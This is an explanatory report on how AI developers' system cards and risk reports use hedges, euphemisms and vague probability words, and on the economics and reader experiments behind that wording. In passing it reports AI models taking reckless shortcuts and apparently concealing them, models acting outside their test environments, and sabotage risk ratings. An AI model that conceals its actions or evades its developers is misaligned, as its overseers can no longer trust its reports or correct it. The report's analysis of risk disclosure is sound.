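# Hedged Language and Euphemism in AI Companies' Risk Reports, and How to Read Them

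## The documents and the kinds of soft wording found in them

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents about how dangerous those models may be. The documents discuss, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, whether it might sabotage its developer, and what the developer has done to prevent either. Regulators, researchers, journalists and customers depend on these documents because few outsiders can test a model as thoroughly as the company that trained it, so the choice of a single word can matter a great deal. When a company rates a catastrophic risk as "very low but not negligible", its staff may be honestly describing their uncertainty. They may also have chosen the phrase because a plainer one would cause trouble with courts, investors or the press.

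### Four kinds of document

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, setting out test results, risks and safeguards. Google DeepMind still uses the older and broader name, "model card". The developer's own staff write the card, for readers who want different things from it. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026) observes that users look for limits, business customers look for assurance, and safety researchers compare test methods. The text can change after release. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and six days later revised the section on alignment, meaning how far the model does what its developers intend.

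A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which extra safeguards apply. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its framework in September 2023. It was the first by any company, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre. The ninth version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July. Senior managers propose changes and the board approves them.

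That policy also commits Anthropic to risk reports, in which the company argues how large the catastrophic risk from its models is. Anthropic issues one every three to six months, whether or not it has just released a model, and the report covers some models that only its staff use. Internal experts write the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it, at least 200 employees receive the full text, and the public gets a redacted version.

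Incident reports describe something that has gone wrong. Some cover the abuse of a model by outsiders. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), for example, describes misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. Others cover the company's own failures, which can become public when outsiders ask about them. In 2026, members of the US Congress asked Anthropic about incidents in which its models had acted outside their test environment. According to a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, Anthropic answered that the earliest incident occurred in April and went unnoticed for roughly three months.

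Companies began publishing these documents voluntarily. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the NTIA, a technology agency in the US Department of Commerce, found that the cards varied greatly in breadth and depth. Some developers hardly took part. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) notes, for example, that Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model released with extensive documentation of this sort. Laws in California and the European Union now make parts of the practice compulsory. Anthropic must publish its risk report under a rule that it wrote and can amend, and it handles legal duties that go beyond its policy in separate documents.

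### From two pages to three hundred

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed that developers release each model with a record of one or two pages. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, presented the idea at a conference in January 2019. Their two worked examples were a smile detector and a classifier of toxic comments. They wanted developers to report performance separately for groups of people, such as by age or skin type, because commercial face analysis systems had done badly on darker-skinned women. Their template covers the model's intended uses, the uses it is unfit for, the metrics, the test data and the results. Most of a card consists of measurements on named data, which leaves little room for soft wording.

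A product such as the Instagram feed combines many models, so in 2022 Meta tried out "system cards" that explained the whole system to ordinary users. According to Samadi, Meta warned in its account of the experiment that one badly chosen word could spoil an explanation. OpenAI published its card for GPT-4 in 2023. More than fifty experts had tested the model, and one question was whether it could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The testers concluded that it probably could not in the setting they tried.

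That "probably" is a judgement. Nobody can measure the chance that a model will contribute to a disaster the way they can measure how often a model misses smiles in test photographs. Somebody has to estimate it, and companies have mostly expressed such estimates in words.

Risk reports put these judgements in a separate document. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wrote the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), as practice for future obligations. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*, the first under the company's new policy, ran to a little over 100 pages. The August edition has 186, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's count (*Anthropic Risk Report*). System cards have grown too. The one for two Claude models released in June 2026 came to 319 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Campsie and colleagues gathered 22 model and system cards totalling about 476,000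 words, and the system cards averaged about 30,700 words each.

Readers short of time will go to the summary, which in the February risk report is a table that reduces the argument to four ratings, one for each danger. Sabotage by the models themselves and help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon are both rated "Very low but not negligible". Automated research is rated "Very low", and help with new kinds of weapon is rated "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

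### Six kinds of soft wording

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens the writer's commitment to a claim. Soft wording includes hedges, mild names for bad events, and sentences that leave out information. Most of the examples below come from Anthropic, whose reports were the longest on average in Campsie and colleagues' collection. A company that publishes more gives its critics more to criticize, and Mowshowitz, who disputes many of the August report's arguments, credits Anthropic with disclosing alarming things it could have withheld.

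The February ratings are verbal probabilities, words that stand for a likelihood. They are undefined because the table gives neither numbers nor a scale. Such ratings can still carry information when compared. In October 2025, Bowman and colleagues put the risk from misaligned models at "very low, but not fully negligible". In 2026, Anthropic called the overall risk for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, "very low, but higher than for previous models". By August the rating for misalignment was "low". The company therefore thinks the risk went up, but readers can't tell from the words whether it went from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, or from one in a thousand to one in fifty.

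Hedged verbs and phrases such as "may", "might" and "we believe" make a claim harder to disprove. In February Anthropic wrote of Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, "We do not believe it has dangerous coherent goals". A single counterexample would disprove a claim that the model has no such goals, but the published sentence would remain true even if the model had them and the staff failed to find them, because it only describes what the staff believe.

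A euphemism is a milder word used in place of a plainer, more alarming one. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* mentions the rare cases when the model "does fail or act strangely". It then describes the model taking reckless measures to finish difficult tasks and, in a few cases with earlier versions, apparently hiding that it had done so. "Strangely" is a mild word for that behavior, but the same passage also uses "reckless" and "quite concerning", so a reader who gets that far has the plain version. A euphemism like this misleads when someone quotes it alone or when the report includes no plain description.

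An agentless passive doesn't identify who or what performs the action. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that "Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated". (Pervasive misalignment here means a model that behaves in ways its developers would reject across a broad range of situations.) The sentence doesn't identify who or what would mitigate the harm. It could be a monitoring program, a human reviewer or good luck, and the likelihood differs for each. Mowshowitz rejects the claim on this point, arguing that if the misalignment is unknown, nobody detected it, and people seldom fix what they have not detected. The report has a long appendix on monitoring, where a reader can look for the missing agent.

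A hypothetical risk statement is a warning that something could happen when it already has. Such statements are familiar from the documents that companies write for investors. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, as the Associated Press reported in *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). Whether this is a hypothetical risk statement depends on whether the danger had already arrived. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had written that it would need to "accelerate our progress on risk mitigations" to keep risks low. There it came close to describing the same danger, but did not admit that the danger had arrived.

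The last kind of soft wording is a comparison with an unstated baseline. The standard phrase is "no meaningful uplift", where uplift is the extra help that a model gives to someone attempting harm. The amount of extra help depends on whether the model is compared with a search engine, a shelf of textbooks or a rival company's model, and as rival models improve, the help that any one model adds to them shrinks towards nothing. In one table of Anthropic's framework, the threshold for known kinds of weapon concerns models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, with no baseline given. The neighbouring row, for new kinds of weapon, has a footnote that sets the baseline as a world with "access only to the best AI models as of 2023".

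### Calibrated hedges and strategic vagueness

A calibrated hedge informs the reader because its strength matches the writer's evidence. OpenAI's staff added a good one when they revised the Astra card. They wrote that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should weigh the good results against the remaining failures, the signs that the model notices when it is being tested, and the limits of monitoring. This weakens the claim and shows where it might not hold.

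Strategic vagueness is wording that a writer keeps less precise than they could because precision would hurt their interests. It is easiest to suspect when the company obviously has the missing information. NTIA compared two of Meta's model cards. For LLaMA, Meta listed the training data by source, including a 67% share for one collection. For LLaMA 2, it mentioned only a "new mix of data from publicly available sources". Meta knew what it had trained the model on, so ignorance cannot explain the change. Even so, NTIA said only that such differences make it hard to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns".

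The difficulty is worse with risk ratings, because an outsider cannot tell whether a more exact answer exists. Suppose one company's experts disagree, with estimates ranging from one in a hundred thousand to one in two hundred. Another company's experts all estimate one in two hundred, but its lawyer advises against publishing the figure. Both companies publish "very low but not negligible". The phrase is a calibrated hedge in the first case and strategic vagueness in the second, but readers cannot tell which from the wording.

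In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "Very low but not negligible," citing real-time filters against weapons-related requests among its protections. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August the company disclosed that those filters had not covered its exchanges with contractors for eleven months, and downgraded the verdict it had given itself in February. The February wording was an honest mistake if the people who wrote it didn't know about the gap, but evasive if they did.

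Vague wording can have innocent explanations other than uncertainty. A rating may have no hidden number behind it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls Anthropic's assessments "a function of vibes", meaning that staff collect a great deal of data and then make a judgement call, and he adds that the decisions are good most of the time. If he is right, "low" could be about as exact as the company's knowledge. Other imprecision protects the public, since a detailed account of how a model might help a poisoner would itself help a poisoner. Anthropic lists public safety among its reasons for redaction, along with legal duties, trade secrets and privacy. It undertakes to disclose the existence of every redaction, but softened wording is not marked in this way.

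Evidence about motive therefore has to come from outside the sentence. The next sections begin with theory about what a company under pressure gains from vague words, and with experiments on how readers interpret them, since vagueness benefits a company only if readers respond to it in certain ways. Studies of many documents come next, and these can show whether wording softens as the stakes rise, but not what the writers knew. Outside reviewers who see non-public material get closer to that. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, an independent evaluator with extensive access agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Independent investigations of incidents follow, because they allow a company's account to be compared with someone else's.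 The report then covers financial disclosures and drug labels, two fields that have dealt with the same problem for longer, and the laws and court cases that can force companies to disclose what they knew. The method for reading a risk report and the tests of possible reporting standards draw on all of these.

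## Theory: why a company under pressure chooses vague words

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when a seller will tell buyers something unwelcome about a product. An AI company with an estimate of a risk faces the same choice. It can publish the estimate, replace it with a vague phrase such as "very low but not negligible", or withhold it. Surprisingly, the earliest models imply that withholding it should gain the company almost nothing.

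### Why silence should give a company away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) both reached this result, which economists now call unravelling. Suppose four AI companies each know the chance that their own model will contribute to a serious accident within a year, and the chances are 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% (invented figures). Outsiders know the four figures but not which company has which. Every company wants outsiders to think its risk is low, and each may stay silent but may not lie.

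If all four stay silent, outsiders assume the average, 9%, for each of them. That makes the companies at 1% and 5% look worse than they are, so they publish. Outsiders can then work out that each silent company has either 10% or 20%, which averages 15%, so the company at 10% publishes too. Outsiders now know that the one company still silent is at 20%.

Vague wording does no better under these rules. If a company announces that its risk is "at most 20%", outsiders ask why it didn't say "at most 10%" and conclude that the risk is 20%. Outsiders this sceptical take every vague phrase to mean the worst figure it could honestly cover.

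AI companies rate their risks in undefined words and readers don't assume the worst, so at least one of the argument's conditions must fail. The argument holds only if outsiders know that the company has an estimate, publishing it has no downside for the company, false figures are discovered, and readers are as suspicious as the ones described above. All four conditions are doubtful for AI risk.

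### Uncertain knowledge and costly disclosure

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) drops the assumption that outsiders know whether a company has an estimate. Suppose the four figures are the same, but each company has an even chance of having made no estimate. A silent company might be hiding 20%, or it might have nothing to publish, in which case its risk averages 9%. Weighting the two possibilities by how likely they are, outsiders put a silent company's risk at 11.2%. The company at 10% publishes because its figure is lower than that, while the company at 20% stays silent and is assumed to be at 11.2%. If only one company in ten lacked an estimate, outsiders would put a silent company's risk at about 16.6%.

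An AI company can plausibly say it has no estimate of a risk. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's assessments come down to judgement calls, there may be no figure behind a rating. In practice managers decide whether to ask their staff for an estimate, whereas Dye treats having one as a matter of luck. A manager who expects a bad answer has a reason not to ask. Each company that doesn't ask also makes it easier for those that did to pass as having no estimate.

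*Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) still assumes an informed company, but adds that publishing hurts it, mainly by helping competitors. Suppose publishing any figure hurts a company as much as 12 extra points of perceived risk would. The safest company, at 1%, would then be as badly off as if outsiders put its risk at 13%. If it stays silent, they put its risk at 9%, so even this company keeps quiet. If publishing did less harm, only companies with worse figures would keep quiet. Outsiders cannot judge silence as harshly as they could if publishing did no harm, because a silent company may have a decent figure and a good reason for not printing it.

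AI companies have good reasons to withhold some information, including public safety. They also face legal risk. The disclosure cost in Verrecchia's model is the same for every company, but the legal cost of publishing a risk estimate probably rises with the estimate, since "the company put it at 20%" would help a plaintiff more than "the company put it at 1%". That gives the riskiest companies the strongest reason to hold back, although the public would want them to disclose the most.

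### Claims that nobody can check

Outsiders can rerun some of a company's tests, but they can't check its estimate of a 12% chance of disaster in the next year. Whether or not a disaster happens, the right estimate could have been 12% or 1%. Only a long run of forecasts can show whether a forecaster is any good, and testing disaster forecasts this way would require repeated disasters.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what people can learn from cheap talk, the economists' term for claims that are free to make and impossible to verify. In their model, a sender who knows some quantity sends a message about it to a receiver, who then makes a decision. Here the sender is a company that knows its risk, and the receiver is a regulator who decides how strict to be. Both want the response to fit the risk, but the company wants a somewhat milder response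 than the regulator does.

Exact messages cannot survive this difference. Put the risk on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and let the company want a response 10 points milder than the regulator does. If the regulator took figures at face value, a company at 50 would report 40. The regulator would learn to add 10, and the company would shade its figure further. In the version of the model that economists usually teach, where each side's loss is the square of the distance from its preferred response, at most two messages can work:

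- "Low" covers everything from 0 to 70, and the regulator responds at the midpoint, 35.
- "High" covers 70 to 100, and the regulator responds at 85.

A company at exactly 70 would like a response of 60, which is 25 points from both the regulator's response to "low" (35) and its response to "high" (85). Companies below 70 do better with "low" and companies above 70 do better with "high", so no company has a reason to lie. If the gap between the response the company wants and the one the regulator wants shrinks to 2 points, as many as five categories can work, with widths of 36, 28, 20, 12 and 4. If the gap grows to 25 points or more, the regulator learns nothing from what the company says.

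In the model, the broadest category is always at the safe end of the scale because the company is tempted to understate risk, so "low" is the least informative word. The model also implies that requiring companies to publish numbers would not be enough by itself. If nobody can check the figure, a company that now writes "low" could write "1%", and regulators would learn to read "1%" as they now read "low".

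In this model, though, vague wording doesn't fool the regulator. "Low" is true and the regulator knows how much the word covers, so it loses only detail. Vague wording misleads people only if they read more into it than it contains. Finding out whether they do takes experiments, including laboratory tests of these models.

### Hints and deniability

Some readers of a risk report may one day be the company's opponents in court. Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008), in *The Logic of Indirect Speech*, asked why people hint at things when a plain statement would be clearer. In one of their cases, a driver stopped for speeding would like to bribe the police officer but doesn't know whether the officer is honest. If the driver openly offers a bribe, a corrupt officer will accept it and an honest one will make an arrest. If the driver offers nothing, either officer will write a ticket. If the driver only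 remarks that perhaps the matter could be settled here, a corrupt officer will understand and let the driver go. An honest officer may understand too, but can't prove a crime and will only write a ticket.

A hedged rating can work in the same way. In February 2026, Anthropic used the rating "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for help with new kinds of weapon. A specialist can take the second half as a warning. A lawyer trying to prove that the company knew of a serious danger has little to quote, and if the lawyer argues instead that the company never warned anyone, the company can quote the second half. The phrase may still be what Anthropic's staff believed. The theory only explains why a company lawyer would approve it but might reject a number.

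Pinker and colleagues add that a plain statement creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that the others know it too. If a company prints "12%", a legislator who wants to act can count on colleagues having seen the same figure. If it prints "low", several legislators may suspect something worse without being sure that the others do, which makes it harder for them to organise a response.

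The driver's trick depends on the honest officer needing proof, and it would fail if the officer could read the driver's diary. A company likewise loses its deniability once a court or an inspector can obtain its internal emails and estimates.

### A worked example with invented costs

The figures in this example are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. A company believes there is a 12% chance of a serious accident with its new model in the next year. It can publish "12%", call the risk "low", or publish nothing. Costs are in millions of dollars.

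Publishing "12%" immediately costs the company 60 in bad press and lost customers. Publishing "low" costs it 5, and saying nothing costs it 15, since some customers and regulators complain. If the accident happens, a company that published "12%" pays 300 in legal and reputational costs, because plaintiffs will argue that it knew the odds and went ahead. It pays 200 if it said "low" and 250 if it gave no warning.

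The expected cost of each choice is the immediate cost plus 12% of the later one. This comes to 60 + 0.12 × 300 = 96 for the number, 5 + 0.12 × 200 = 29 for "low", and 15 + 0.12 × 250 = 45 for silence. "Low" has the lowest expected cost by a wide margin, so a company could choose it without bad intent. The table shows how four changes to the penalties affect these totals.

| Penalties | Publish "12%" | Say "low" | Say nothing |
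|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 96 | 29 | 45 |
| Every company pays 500 more after an accident | 156 | 89 | 105 |
| A company that published its number pays nothing after an accident | 60 | 29 | 45 |
| Fine of 150 for hiding an estimate; investigators look only after an accident and find it half the time | 96 | 38 | 54 |
| Fine of 150 for hiding an estimate; inspectors check the files with a 50% chance every year, accident or not | 96 | 104 | 120 |

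Heavier damages after an accident add 60 to the cost of every choice, so their ranking stays the same. Complete legal protection for companies that publish a number doesn't change the ranking either, because most of the cost of publishing comes from headlines that day. (US securities law offers a weaker protection of this kind for some forecasts.) A fine for hiding the estimate helps very little if investigators look only after an accident, since there is an 88% chance that no accident happens.

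Publishing the number is the cheapest choice only under routine inspection. The fine then has to exceed 134, twice the 67 difference in cost between publishing the number and writing "low", because inspectors come only half the time. The fine could be smaller if all companies had to publish numbers, because a figure of 12% would stand out less. If that reduced the immediate cost of publishing it from 60 to 10, any fine over 34 would be enough.

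This arrangement has the same weakness as Dye's model, because inspectors can only find an estimate that exists. A company whose staff never wrote down the 12% estimate can keep saying "low" at a cost of 29, so a fine for hiding estimates works only if companies also have a duty to make them.

Sceptical readers could have the same effect as inspectors. If customers and investors assumed the worst whenever a company wrote "low" or nothing, either choice might cost it 80 on the day. The totals would then be 104 and 110, and the company would publish its 12% figure even without the threat of a fine.

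### The argument that alarm is good for business

The argument so far assumes that the company wants to sound safe. Many critics think AI companies want to sound dangerous, because a product that could end the world must be very powerful, and investors and customers pay for power. David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Regulatory capture here means frightening governments into rules that the largest companies can afford and their smaller rivals can't. Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, argues from the political left that executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of how to regulate their companies.

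The critics have some evidence from the documents. Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, using a test copy without some of the browser's defences. The model fully succeeded 72% of the time. Nearly all of the successes used two bugs that the browser's makers have since fixed, and without those two bugs the rate fell to 4.4%. Anthropic published both figures, but the larger one is more likely to make headlines, and at least one well-known commentator repeated it alone.

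Defenders reply that a company trying to sell software to businesses would rarely advertise that its product might be extremely dangerous, and wouldn't volunteer mistakes that outsiders would have struggled to find. Yet Anthropic has admitted that it accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is doing. Companies have also backed some warnings with expensive decisions. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026 after the model failed the company's own safety tests. OpenAI also stopped training its most advanced models, according to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026). A critic can still answer that a company might hold back a model because it is unfinished and take credit for caution.

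In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) accepts that AI companies are flawed messengers and that people can reasonably accuse them of marketing and shifting blame, but he thinks their warnings deserve attention anyway. That seems right, since a company can profit from a warning that is true. (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

The cost example suggests a limit to the marketing theory. Suppose publishing "12%" brought in 80 from investors impressed by such a powerful model. The expected cost of publishing the number would fall from 96 to 16, which is less than the cost of "low", even without action by a regulator. If frightening percentages attracted this much investment, risk reports would be full of them. Instead, they contain ratings like "very low but not negligible".

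The two pressures probably affect different statements. A company gains when people believe that AI in general, or its own model, is powerful, but loses when they believe the model it is selling now is likely to hurt them. Readers can therefore expect vivid language about capabilities and mild language about the risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview fits this pattern. The company limited access to the model because of its hacking ability but rated its overall risk as very low. An honest company would write the same way if its model were very capable and its safeguards worked, so the pattern is weak evidence of spin.

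### Who writes and edits the documents

The public knows little about how particular sentences in risk reports are written, and OpenAI's job advertisements give the clearest view of the process. In *Safety Transparency Editor, Safety Systems*, OpenAI seeks someone to lead the "narrative, framing, and technical writing and editing" of a system card for a major launch. The editor would also explain new test methods to policymakers and journalists, and build an AI-assisted workflow to make the documents more consistent. The post is in the safety organisation, not marketing, and the documents are meant to explain uncertainty, among other things.

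OpenAI's *Research Communications Manager, Safety* advertises a separate post that involves spotting "reputational, scientific, policy, or misinterpretation risks" early and preparing messaging guidance for sensitive safety research. The safety review itself draws on legal and policy staff as well as researchers and engineers, according to OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety*. So people whose job includes protecting the company's reputation work close to the text. Job advertisements can't show whether any of them ever changed "likely" to "possible". Such a job also legitimately includes correcting phrases that journalists would misread, which looks the same as softening from outside.

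Former employees have complained more about what OpenAI chose not to publish than about its wording. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for more advanced AI, gave limits on publishing as one reason he resigned in 2024, according to *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. According to eWeek, people who spoke anonymously to WIRED suggested that OpenAI had become warier of publishing research on economic harms such as lost jobs and preferred to highlight good news.

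David Robinson is the best-placed witness so far. He joined OpenAI in 2023, led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, and announced his resignation in *The Atlantic* on October 3, 2026. He also led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework, according to a Chinese summary of his essay, 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, describes him as a go-between who led the people who explain the models to the outside world. Robinson is not a programmer or a data scientist.

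Robinson criticized OpenAI's culture and speed, writing that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and takes less care than he thinks necessary. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that its habit of releasing a model, finding the problems and then fixing them "guarantees periodic failures". According to 爱范儿, in three and a half years he never met a colleague with a background in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring.

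This is good evidence that the person responsible for the reports came to think the company was not careful enough. It also suggests that his team wrote to launch deadlines, which could make the wording unintentionally loose. But neither Constantin nor 爱范儿 mentions any claim that lawyers or executives softened a sentence, or that a report hid something its writers knew. Robinson called his former colleagues smart, hard-working and people who "try to make good choices", which doesn't sound like an accusation of deceit.

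His silence about wording proves little either way, for the reason Dye gave. He may have had nothing to tell, a duty of confidentiality, or a reason to be cautious. That same week, news broke that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers, who the company said had mishandled sensitive information. Some online commenters suspected that the essay was marketing ahead of a sale of OpenAI's shares.

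Robinson's move also allows a rough comparison of how people write inside and outside a company. He wrote in his own name that OpenAI "is failing". Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI employee, has put the chance of human extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50%, according to The News International, and no company's risk report contains a figure like that. The cost model would predict this difference, since a former employee doesn't pay the company's legal bills. But people who are more worried are also more likely to leave, and Irving's figure covers the whole technology, not one company's model.

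Marshall raises a possibility that none of the economic models covers. He suspects that anyone who works somewhere for three years absorbs many of its assumptions, and he thought he heard some of them in the way Robinson talked about "rogue behavior" in an interview. Writers who have absorbed a company's vocabulary may use its mild words in good faith, without a lawyer telling them to.

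## Experiments on how readers take vague risk words

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a senior official in the CIA office that produced the estimates, what odds the phrase meant. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he said he personally put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

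Kent then asked the members of the board that had approved the wording what probability they had meant. One had meant about 20%, another 80%, and the others fell in between. Each had a fairly definite view, but the phrase was loose enough for all of them to sign without noticing that they disagreed. The wording was therefore neither a calibrated hedge nor strategic vagueness. A rating such as "very low but not negligible" could come about in the same way, since several people must agree on it too.

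Kent and a colleague drew up a scale of five phrases. "Almost certain" stood for about 93%, "probable" for 75%, "probably not" for 30%, give or take 10 points, and "almost certainly not" for 7%, with "chances about even" in the middle. Some of his colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought the scale gave language bogus precision, and he gave up hope of printing it in every estimate. He listed "we believe" as a synonym for "probable", and "we believe that … not" as a synonym for "probably not". By that list, Anthropic's sentence "We do not believe it has dangerous coherent goals" would mean a 20% to 40% chance that Claude Opus 4.6 had such goals. Anthropic presumably meant a much smaller chance, but the sentence doesn't give one.

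A CIA survey asked analysts and policy readers what probability they took vague phrases to mean. For "serious possibility", the most common answer was 60% among analysts and 70% among policy readers. Only about half of each group answered within ten points of their group's most common answer.

### Two official scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, tells its authors to use seven phrases with fixed probability ranges. US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which also has seven. The table shows the IPCC scale from its 2007 report beside the American one.

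| IPCC phrase | IPCC range | ICD 203 phrase | ICD 203 range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | above 99% | Almost certainly | 95–99% |
| Very likely | above 90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | above 66% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
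| Exceptionally unlikely | below 1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

The same words mean different things on the two scales. An event with a 15% chance is "very unlikely" to a US analyst but only "unlikely" to a climate scientist. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so "likely" includes everything that is "very likely". Britain's defence intelligence service had a third scale, on which "unlikely" meant 15–20%. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) found that the British and American scales differed on every phrase, and that neither was based on systematic research into how people use the words.

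Both scales are also coarse at the low end, where AI companies place their catastrophic risks. A chance of one in a million and a chance of one in 200 are both "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC scale, and the American scale has no phrase for anything below 1%.

### What numbers readers give the words

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois, 60% of them students, to read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave the probability they thought the scientists meant by its probability word. Some saw only the sentences, some could also open the IPCC's table of probability ranges, and others saw a range printed beside each word.

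When the text did not include the official probability ranges, 53% of readers' best estimates fell outside them. Printing the ranges cut that to 41%. Estimates tended to err towards the middle of the scale. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely", which officially means above 90%, to mean less than 70%. Without the ranges, the median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". With the range printed, the median for "very unlikely" fell to 17%, still above the official ceiling of 10%.

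Readers' trouble with the low-probability words may come partly from the test itself. To get enough sentences with these words, the researchers rewrote some as double negatives, such as one saying it was very unlikely that heat waves would not become more frequent. But people in a larger US survey in 2012 also barely distinguished "unlikely" from "likely" on average. Their average best estimates were 44% for "unlikely" and 54% for "likely", according to *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019).

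Budescu and three colleagues then repeated the exercise in 25 samples and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. Each person read eight IPCC sentences. One group could consult the table of ranges, and the other saw the range beside every word. Budescu (2016) reports in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* that readers in every sample took the words to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Wintle and colleagues, printing the range beside each word raised the share of best estimates that matched the official meaning from 27% to 40%. It also brought the readings in different languages closer together. People who had to click to see the table did so only one time in eight.

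Even with the range in front of them, most readers gave a figure outside it. Budescu attributes this partly to the scale, whose extreme categories are narrower than ordinary usage. Ho and colleagues built new ranges from the way Americans use the words and tested them on the Australian and British samples. About 40% of responses matched the new ranges, compared with about 26% for the IPCC's own. Most responses still fell outside because people differ too much in how they use the words for any single set of ranges to fit them all.

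Wintle and colleagues ran a similar test with the American scale. They recruited 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, and showed them eight statements from US intelligence reports. Participants gave the lowest and highest probability each phrase could mean, along with a best estimate. The researchers measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one. If someone says "very unlikely" means 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

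| How readers could see the official range | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| By clicking to open a table | 39% | 64% |
| By holding the mouse over the phrase | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets beside the phrase | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people who could click through to the table did so. A company would therefore help many more readers by writing the range beside each rating than by defining "low" in an appendix.

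In the test by Wintle and colleagues, people who were good with numbers kept closer to the official meanings, and older people did slightly worse, but education made no detectable difference. In the climate surveys, people's interpretations also varied with their ideology and prior beliefs about climate change. Ho and colleagues tested 34 Canadian and 27 British intelligence analysts and found that even these professionals interpreted the words differently from the official scales.

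None of these researchers tested an AI company's risk rating. "Unlikely" describes only a probability, whereas "low risk" may also reflect how bad the outcome would be. The experiments also dealt with fairly common events, and readers seem to be worst at interpreting words for rare ones. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of health studies, found that people interpreted "rare" as 10% on average, and drug labels have the same problem. If readers treat "very low" in the same way, a company that believes the chance of disaster is one in 100,000 would frighten people less by printing the figure. A company whose estimate is 12% might still prefer the word, partly because of how such words affect decisions.

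### Equal odds, different reactions

"There is a small chance of an accident" draws attention to the accident happening, while "an accident is unlikely" draws attention to it not happening. Psychologists call phrases like the first positive and phrases like the second negative, whether or not the event is welcome. Teigen and Brun (2003) found that people rate positive phrases as more optimistic when they want the event to happen.

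The choice of phrase also changes decisions. *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions* (Teigen and Brun, 1999), as summarised by Wintle and colleagues, describes an experiment in which one group read that a medical treatment had "some possibility" of helping and another read that its effect was "quite uncertain". Almost three times as many people endorsed the treatment in the first group, although a separate group had assigned the two phrases the same numerical probability.

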